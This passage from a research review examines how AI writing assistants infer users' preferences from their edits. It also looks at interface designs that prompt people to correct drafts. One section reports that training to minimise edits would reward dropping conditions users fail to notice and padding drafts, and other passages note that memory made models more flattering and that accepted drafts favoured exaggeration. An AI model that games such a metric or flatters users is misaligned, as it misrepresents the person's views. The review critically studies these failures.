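### Eleven preferences from one edit

One example from the human experiment shows how an assistant can learn the wrong thing from a low-effort edit. The task was to edit a summary of a Google research tool so that young children would find it exciting and fun to listen to. The participant shortened it, replaced the release dates with "It's somewhat new" and left in the phrase "AI-driven". From this edit, GPT-4o inferred eleven preferences, including a "straightforward and factual tone" and a lack of imagery.

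The original draft had no imagery, and the participant hadn't added any. GPT-4o had instructions to infer preferences from changes the user had made "(or not made)", so it recorded the lack of imagery as a preference. Following that preference would have moved the next draft away from the assigned goal. In another case, GPT-4o correctly recorded that a user had shortened a summary significantly, but it didn't record the lengths, and later summaries were no shorter.

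The earlier results by Gao and by Misra are therefore best read as evidence that a model can recover a preference from edits that express it consistently, but they are weak evidence of how much less a real person would have to edit. The finding that preferences depend on context seems more likely to apply to real users, since people also write differently for children and for managers. The models in these studies are several generations old. Newer ones may infer preferences better, but they still can't learn a preference from edits if users don't make the edits that would show it.

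The hidden preferences in these tests all concerned format, tone and wording, not opinions. A 73% reduction in editing therefore does not measure whether the assistant would state someone's position more faithfully.

### Three lessons from "cycle lane"

Even a careful edit leaves open how widely its lesson applies. When the Mill Road resident changed "dedicated cycling infrastructure" to "cycle lane", the assistant could have stored "use plain words", "avoid planning jargon" or "this reader is local". All three explain the edit. Suppose the resident's next notes read: "Object to the 40 flats behind the school. Pick-up traffic is bad, flats will make it worse." The drafts would differ:

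| Stored lesson | Next draft |
|---|---|
| Use plain words | "I'm against the 40 flats behind the school. Traffic is bad at pick-up time, and the flats will make it worse." |
| Avoid planning jargon | "I wish to object to the 40 flats behind the school. Congestion at pick-up time is considerable, and the flats will exacerbate it." |
| This reader is local | "I object to the 40 flats. You know what it's like outside the school at pick-up time, and they'll make it worse." |

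If the resident changes "exacerbate" to "make worse", the assistant has reason to prefer the broader lesson about plain words. If the resident sends the second draft unchanged, CIPHER would treat that as confirming the narrower lesson, although the resident may just have found "exacerbate" tolerable. The third draft would be a mistake if the objection went to a planning inspector in another city.

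The lessons differ more outside council business. If the resident is an accountant, an assistant that learned "use plain words" could remove necessary terms from a report to a client, while one that learned "avoid planning jargon" would leave the report alone. If the resident made the edit to specify a painted lane instead of a separate track, it contains no lesson about style.

### Preferences applied in the wrong place

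Models have trouble applying a preference only in the right situations, even when it is worded correctly. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested 100 pieces of feedback that each applied only in some contexts. They trained models to follow the feedback where it applied and to behave as before elsewhere. This greatly reduced use of the feedback where it didn't apply, and only slightly reduced it where it did. But the researchers knew the scope of each piece of feedback, whereas an edit like "cycle lane" has no stated scope.

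Newer models that keep preferences in memory still apply them where they don't belong. *BenchPreS* (2026) found that models which more often followed a preference where it belonged also more often followed it where it didn't. The models differed in how strongly they applied preferences overall, but showed little skill at choosing when to apply them. *PairPref* (2026) used 1,227 pairs of situations and found that models could often choose the suitable reply when given options, yet applied the preference in both situations when they wrote the replies themselves. An assistant may therefore correctly explain when a rule applies and still break it in a draft.

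Better storage helps only partly. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) compared four memory systems for personal assistants. The systems that searched for relevant memories chose no better than an assistant without memory. One that kept notes in files did better and detected changes in preferences, but still applied preferences too widely. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory also made models more flattering and more likely to reuse the same framing across related questions. If someone writes to the council about several plans, an assistant that reuses framing could give every comment the same argument.

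*TellOnce* (2026) describes a more cautious system for coding assistants, which stores each rule with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and creates no lasting rule if it can't reliably determine the scope. By that standard, the "cycle lane" edit should change only the present comment, and the assistant should create no rule from it until other edits narrow down the explanation.

PROSE splits its description of a user's writing preferences into separate items and checks each one against other texts by the same user. This check removed "include metric prefixes explicitly", which came from the subject of a single text. It improved scores by less than two percentage points on average, and it sometimes discarded good preferences. For instance, it rejected "use rhetorical questions sparingly" because the user used them more often than "sparingly" suggests.

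An assistant can also show the person what it has inferred. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words*, with experiments on moral dilemmas and film choices that each had about 450 participants. When people corrected the description of their preferences, the model predicted their other choices better. Choosing a film is simpler than stating a view, but a resident could probably quickly strike out an inference such as "this reader is local".

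### Habits and views

An assistant can generalize more safely from edits to style than from edits to opinions. Someone who writes "help" instead of "assistance" to a friend, a landlord and an employer probably does so out of habit, and an assistant can reasonably write "help" in the next letter. The condition about the bus stop applies only to the plan for Mill Road. An assistant that stored it as "supports plans only with conditions" might add an invented condition to a comment on a library. If it stored a change from "vital" to "useful" as "prefers mild language", it might weaken an objection the resident wanted to make forcefully.

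Repetition helps to identify a habit only if the texts cover different subjects. A resident's five comments on bus routes might all favour public transport, so a check for repetition would count that view as a habit. Applying it to a comment on parking would be a mistake, because the resident may think differently about that. The assistant could keep the condition as a record of what the resident said about Mill Road, use it if the subject comes up again, and let the resident's latest words override it.

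*DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an email assistant that applies a version of this distinction. It learns from edits to an email's format and style, such as changing "Best regards" to "Thanks", but not from edits to its content. It also records the situation in which the edit occurred and doesn't guess at motives. This is a sensible default, although style and content can be hard to tell apart, as with the clinicians' change from "pain" to "myalgia".

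### Separate updates for separate kinds of feedback

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, a method that sorts feedback by how broadly it should apply before training on it. SLIFT splits a user's follow-up message into separate points and compares each with the original task. A point is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer to the task would satisfy it, and a "Spec" if only some valid answers would. Points that are unclear, conflicting or unrelated to the task are "Null". In the paper's example, a factual correction and a length limit are Fixes, a request for a kitchen analogy is a Spec, and a request for an unrelated poem is Null.

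Fixes change the model's default behaviour. Specs train a second component that takes the task and the finished draft as input and either leaves the draft alone or suggests a refinement. Null points have no effect.

On a test with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised one small model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 out of 100 and another's from 49.8 to 53.2. The second model reached only 51.1 when Fixes and Specs both changed the default behaviour. When the model had no examples of leaving a draft alone to learn from, its score on a separate test of following instructions fell from 69.7% to 57.6%.

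Gains from real users' feedback were smaller. The second model's win rate against the answers users had originally received rose by only about one percentage point. The quality of the feedback may partly explain this. Li and colleagues had a model judge whether feedback was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. Feedback met all four criteria in 97.0% of simulated tasks and 50.4% of real ones. Matching the two sets for type of task hardly changed the gap. This is further evidence that tests with simulated users make learning look easier than it is.

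SLIFT's categories only partly fit the corrections to the Mill Road comment. The bus-stop condition is a Fix, because the notes contained it and any valid comment must include it. "Cycle lane" is probably a Spec. The clause about the mother is probably a Spec too, since a valid comment could include it or leave it out. SLIFT would therefore also train on that clause, even though the notes don't mention her. Corrections that add new information would need their own category.

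### Why fewer edits can mean a worse draft

Most of these systems count a draft as better if the person changes less of it. Training to minimise edits therefore rewards good drafts, but it also rewards mistakes that people overlook or tolerate.

Suppose an assistant can write the Mill Road comment in two ways. A clumsy version keeps the bus-stop condition, and the resident always changes 4 words to improve the phrasing. A smooth version drops the condition, which takes 9 words to restore. If the resident notices the omission one time in five, the smooth version is edited by 1.8 words on average. An assistant that minimises edits would choose the smooth version as long as the resident noticed the omission less than 44% of the time.

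Misra and colleagues divide the edit distance by the length of the draft, which also gives the assistant an incentive to write longer drafts. Four changed words in a 40-word comment give a normalized distance of 0.1. If the assistant pads the comment to 80 words and the resident still changes only four, the normalized distance falls to 0.05.

The reranking results in the UK experiments suggest that an assistant learning from which drafts people accept would also favour exaggeration. It might then treat each accepted exaggeration as evidence that the person likes strong language.

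Baumler and colleagues found that personal letters stayed closer to the model's style than to the writer's own, even after editing. A model trained on the edited letters would therefore partly learn its own style.

Text that a person writes without seeing a draft avoids this influence, which is why Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues used it in their test. Gröner and Chiou point out that asking people to write from scratch would make an assistant less pleasant to use. Using emails the person wrote before they had the assistant would require no extra work. The assistant could learn from them that the resident writes "help" and rarely uses semicolons, though the emails are unlikely to mention the bus stop on Mill Road.

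## Tests of ways to invite and check corrections

An assistant can't learn from corrections people don't make, and general warnings about AI didn't lead people to make more of them in the UK experiments. Other designs prompt people more specifically by asking them questions before drafting, leaving gaps in the draft, marking individual changes or asking for a critique.

These designs act at different points in the work, which *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) divides into three parts. The paper defines interactive alignment as a person and an AI system reaching agreement during use. Specification alignment is agreement on what the person wants. Process alignment is agreement on how the system will produce it, which gives the person some view of the work and control over it. Evaluation alignment means that the person can understand the result and check it against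 what they wanted.

In their example, someone asks a coding assistant to "Write a TODO app". The assistant could first list the features it plans to include, then name the code libraries it will use, and finally let the person run the app somewhere safe. A person can check a comment to a council only by reading it and comparing it with what they think, so evaluation is probably the hardest stage for a draft that states an opinion. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) adds that a model can give correct answers and still fail at this stage if users can't verify them. *SPEAR* (2026) extends the account to maintaining and repairing a shared understanding over time, and a correction is one such repair.

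### Questions before drafting

An assistant can ask the user for missing content before it writes a draft. Miura, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* with ResQ, a tool for replying to formal emails. GPT-4o reads the incoming email and writes a multiple-choice question for each point that needs an answer. If a manager asks someone to take charge of the company's fixed assets, ResQ might ask whether they accept the role and whether they can handle the annual inventory. The user can pick answers, add their own or ignore the questions, and ResQ then drafts the reply.

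Twelve people replied to six emails with ResQ, six by writing their own instructions for the model, and six without AI. With ResQ they typed less than when they wrote instructions and found the work less demanding. They also produced more text per second, but that measure includes the model's words, so a wordy draft would raise it. Outside readers rated the ResQ replies higher than the unaided ones, but not significantly higher than those from written instructions.

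However, participants felt less that they had written the reply, and less in control of its content, than when they instructed the model themselves, perhaps because the tool determined what there was to discuss.

The participants played assigned roles with supplied schedules and backgrounds, so they had no views of their own for the questions to bring out. The study is good evidence that questions get facts into a draft with little effort. It didn't test whether they also uncover conditions and reasons, though that seems likely. Asking "Does your support depend on anything?" would probably have brought up the bus stop even if the Mill Road resident had left it out of the notes, and asking "Why does the stop matter to you?" would have brought up the mother.

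Multiple-choice questions can misrecord people's reasons for their opinions. If one option is "it's safer for children", the resident may tick it because it is true, even if it was never their reason. The assistant would then have it on record as the resident's reason, which is harder to detect later than a reason the model added by itself. An open question avoids this but takes more typing. The assistant in *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) can ask either kind and can also offer a slider. Residents could use a slider to rate how strongly they hold a view, but in the UK experiments, drafts based on a 0-to-100 rating were among the most distorted, so a number alone is unlikely to settle whether the resident would say "vital" or "useful".

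### Letting people see stored preferences

The assistant may also have stored preferences from earlier work, and some of them will be wrong for the present text. *Promptile* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of the same name that shows people these preferences. It searches a person's chat history for instructions that seem to have worked, such as "use simple language", and stores each as a separate fragment. When the person starts a new request, the system shows the fragments that look relevant. The person can delete, reword or rearrange them before the model sees them, and the system gives lower priority to fragments the person often rejects.

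Sixteen students used Promptile for one task and ordinary ChatGPT, with its memory on, for another. Both tasks involved reading an academic paper rather than drafting text.

| Average per task | Promptile | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | 51 | 92 |
| Length of final request (characters) | 206 | 177 |
| Rounds of conversation | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Time spent on input (seconds) | 146 | 137 |

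Students typed less, and this was the only difference that was clearly more than chance. They didn't save time on input, because they spent the time this freed reading and sorting fragments.

Fifteen of the 16 people changed at least one suggestion. On average, they reused 4.9 fragments per task and deleted 1.2. An assistant that applied its stored preferences without showing them would presumably have applied the deleted ones too. This fits the earlier finding that models apply preferences too widely, and it shows that people will remove a misplaced preference when they can see it.

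For drafts, such a display can expose errors of register and personal style before they occur. It can't show that a draft has dropped a condition or reveal a reason that the resident has never mentioned. The person also has to check the display every time, even when all the stored preferences are right.

### Drafts that need finishing

Another way to prevent an empty edit is to supply text that nobody could send as it stands. In *Ai.llude* (Zhou and Sterman, 2024), 27 creative writers each spent about an hour on a short story. They could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for a fluent continuation or a deliberately unfinished one. The unfinished continuation combined four unrelated fragments: a plot turn, a detail of the setting, a minor background event and a joking continuation.

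The writers kept 60% of the words in the fluent suggestions and 16% in the unfinished ones. Much of this difference comes from the design, because the fragments were alternatives and a writer who used one of the four unchanged would keep only about 25% of the words. The number of edits is better evidence of effort. Writers made an average of 795 insertions and deletions per unfinished suggestion and 444 per fluent one, although these counts include new sentences typed in the middle of a suggestion.

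Some writers said the fragments helped them compare directions for the story, but also found them messier and more work. After a pilot, Zhou and Sterman dropped an early version that had no punctuation or capital letters because it was too hard to read. The amount of rewriting correlated only weakly with sense of ownership (0.1 to 0.3), too weakly to establish a link with 27 people.

An opinion needs a more targeted gap than a story does. An assistant could write, "I support the cycle lane on Mill Road only if the bus stop stays, because", and let the resident finish the sentence. The resident would have to give the reason in their own words, which would provide both new information and a sample of their personal style. The gap would not help with faults in the part the assistant wrote. It also hands back some of the work the resident asked the assistant to do, and a resident with no particular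 reason in mind might invent one.

### Good drafts and poor drafts

Writing a poor draft is different from leaving a gap in one, and a study of audio description suggests that a poor draft does not keep people alert. Audio description is narration of what a video shows, for people who are blind or have low vision. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Ihorn and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners described five short videos. They wrote some descriptions from scratch, started others from a draft made with a minimal instruction, and started the rest from a draft made with professional guidelines and information about the video.

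| | From scratch | Minimal instruction | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 38 | 31 | 14 |
| Share of the draft kept | | 67% | 93% |
| People who included a missing ingredient | 14 of 16 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 8 |

The time for working from scratch is based on only two cooking videos, which were among the easier ones. The share of the draft that was kept comes from an index that weights wording and timing equally.

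The last row concerns half a teaspoon of baking powder, which one cooking video showed prominently and both AI drafts left out. Nearly everyone who wrote from scratch included it. People with the better draft included it less often, and only one person with the poorer draft did. The groups are small, but it makes sense that people can make many corrections and still miss an important omission. People with the poorer drafts were busy deleting an average of 11 passages per video, mostly because the passages repeated each other, compared with one for the better drafts.

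The problem with the better drafts was that most editors did not correct some of the errors. One description of an origami video gave a turn of the paper as 45 degrees when the video showed 90, and only one of 13 editors corrected it. Another gave the wrong position for a circle on a diagram of a neuron. Only two of 15 editors revised that description, and one of them only removed a word.

Editors also stayed close to a draft's wording, an effect known as anchoring. One person working on a clip from the film *Tangled* added that a character was hiding behind some clothes, but called her "the woman", as the poorer draft did, instead of "Rapunzel". An assistant trained on this edit would correctly learn to mention the hiding, but might also learn that "the woman" was acceptable to the editor.

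A resident knows their own conditions better than a beginner knows a cooking video, so the omission rates probably don't apply to residents. The warning about effort may still apply, because a resident who has to cut three paragraphs of padding has less attention left for noticing that the draft omits a bus stop.

Do and colleagues suggest holding the draft back until people have watched the video once. For an opinion, the equivalent would be to have people write down their view before seeing the draft. But the UK writers did that and still left most drafts unchanged, so writing first is unlikely to be enough unless people also get help comparing their own text with the draft.

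### Approving each change

Laban, Vig and colleagues (2023) built an editor called InkSync, which they describe in *Beyond the Chat*. When a person asks for a revision, InkSync marks each proposed change in the existing document instead of returning a whole new text. It strikes through deleted words and shows new ones in colour, and the person accepts or dismisses each change. In a survey of 64 office workers, 17% said they copied a chatbot's new version in full, a habit this design tries to prevent.

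In the first test, 52 people used different versions of the editor to tailor a travel agency's sales emails to imaginary customers. The 192 finished emails contained 53 minor and 22 major factual errors.

| Type of error | Minor | Major | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 24 | 3 | An "unrepeatable adventure" |
| Unsuitable for the customer | 18 | 6 | Cycling, for a retired person with limited mobility |
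| Wrong about the destination | 11 | 13 | Swimming at Iguazu Falls, where it isn't allowed |

These are minimum counts, because the researchers checked only the possible errors that GPT-4 had listed. None of the categories covers errors about the writer, such as giving them an opinion they don't hold. The second row concerns the email's intended recipient.

Having people approve changes didn't keep errors out. In one test, people wrote 30 emails with a chat assistant whose changes they could accept with one click, and those emails had 15 minor and 5 major errors. When the same kind of assistant only gave advice, which people had to copy in by hand, 29 emails had 6 minor and 5 major errors. The one-click emails also contained more recommendations (5.5 on average against 4.3), so there was more to get wrong. Making changes easier to accept seems to increase both recommendations and errors.

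InkSync therefore also has the model flag any change that adds information the document didn't contain. Each flagged change comes with a warning and suggested web searches for checking it. A manual check of 200 changes agreed with the flags 97.5% of the time. In a second study with 35 people, the researchers told the model to put subtle errors in about half its suggestions. Participants rejected 23.4% of the false suggestions without the flags and 43.5% with them. They seem to have done the task without flags first, so practice may explain part of the gain. When another participant then audited the email, with all the AI text highlighted, editing and auditing together caught 73% of the false suggestions.

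The flag helped, perhaps because it points to a particular phrase, unlike a general warning. Still, the first reader missed more than half of the false suggestions. Checking one took 44 seconds on average.

The resident could check an opinion more quickly than a fact, since they know without searching whether a reason is theirs. The audit would work less well for opinions, because a colleague can look up Iguazu Falls but not what the resident thinks. The flags are well suited to catching additions, the most common fault in the French consultation. They might catch "It is vital for our town", which appears nowhere in the resident's notes.

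Lost content is harder to flag. If InkSync edits the resident's own paragraph, a deleted condition appears struck through. In a new draft based on notes, a missing condition leaves no mark. An assistant could make the comparison in the other direction and list whatever is in the notes but not in the draft. Neither list would include anything the resident never wrote down. Marked changes do expose wrong register, since each swapped word is visible, but the resident has to decide on every swap.

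### Suggesting corrections selectively

An assistant can also guess what the person will want changed and offer the guesses as buttons. Kikuta proposes this but worries that frequent wrong guesses would annoy people. Kikuta's best model included the right edit request among five guesses 47% of the time. To prevent this annoyance, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and the five guesses and estimates the probability that one of them is right. The assistant shows the guesses only if that probability exceeds a threshold.

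Kikuta set one threshold so that a fifth of the lists in a separate set of conversations would pass. On the test conversations about 28% passed, and 62% of those included the right request. Per 1,000 drafts, this works out as follows:

| | Always show | Show selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of guesses shown | 1,000 | 280 |
| Lists with the right request | 470 | 174 |
| Lists without it | 530 | 106 |

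The gate removes 80% of the useless lists and 63% of the useful ones, which is only somewhat better than hiding lists at random. Given one right and one wrong list from the best predictor, it scores the right one higher 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much a useless list bothers people, and Kikuta didn't test the system with users. A person who can easily ignore five buttons might prefer to see them every time. The test also includes only drafts that people asked to change, while in everyday use many drafts need no change or get none. The data therefore can't show whether a button would prompt someone to request a change they otherwise wouldn't have requested.

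Buttons work best for complaints about length and register, which are short and fairly predictable. They may help with lost content if the model detects that the draft doesn't match the notes. They help least with new information, which the model could seldom guess. A gate that works well would tend to hide the buttons in those cases, so the person would see no suggestions when they have the most to add, and may conclude that the draft is fine.

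### Asking everyone for a critique

All of these designs still allow the person to say nothing about the finished text. The Habermas Machine, a system named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, makes criticism a step in the procedure. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure, in which a small group considers a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

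1. Each person writes a short statement of their opinion.
2. A model writes a number of candidate statements for the group, for example 32. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them, and a voting rule combines the predictions to select the best candidates.
3. The participants rank these candidates themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
4. Each person writes a critique of the winner.
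5. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the participants rank those.
6. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators by a modest majority of 56%. More importantly for corrections, they approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort they had put in.

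A critique can bring out all three faults. A participant can object that the statement drops a condition, add a reason that wasn't in their original opinion, or complain about the tone. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that having to explain an objection pushes people beyond their first opinion. This is useful for deliberation, but it makes the critique harder to interpret as a correction, because the critique may express a view the person didn't hold when they began.

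The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the statements revised after the critiques gave minority opinions too much weight. Perhaps people in the minority had more to object to, and the model responded to the volume of criticism. An assistant revising one person's draft could make a similar mistake by giving the latest complaint more weight than everything in the original notes.

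Approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The system looks for a statement that the group will endorse, and someone may endorse one that omits their own condition. Several critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free exchange that Habermas had in mind. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in a debate, and participants in this procedure never speak to each other. These objections matter less for a personal draft, where only the author has to agree with the text.

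The effort required of participants matters more. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that this kind of system speeds up the mediator's work, but that participants still have to read, write and come back. Fifteen minutes is reasonable for a public policy question but far too long for a routine email. A less demanding version might ask a single question, such as "Is there anything here you wouldn't say?", and only when the text states an opinion that other people will act on. The resident might well answer "vital", a word they had overlooked before being asked.
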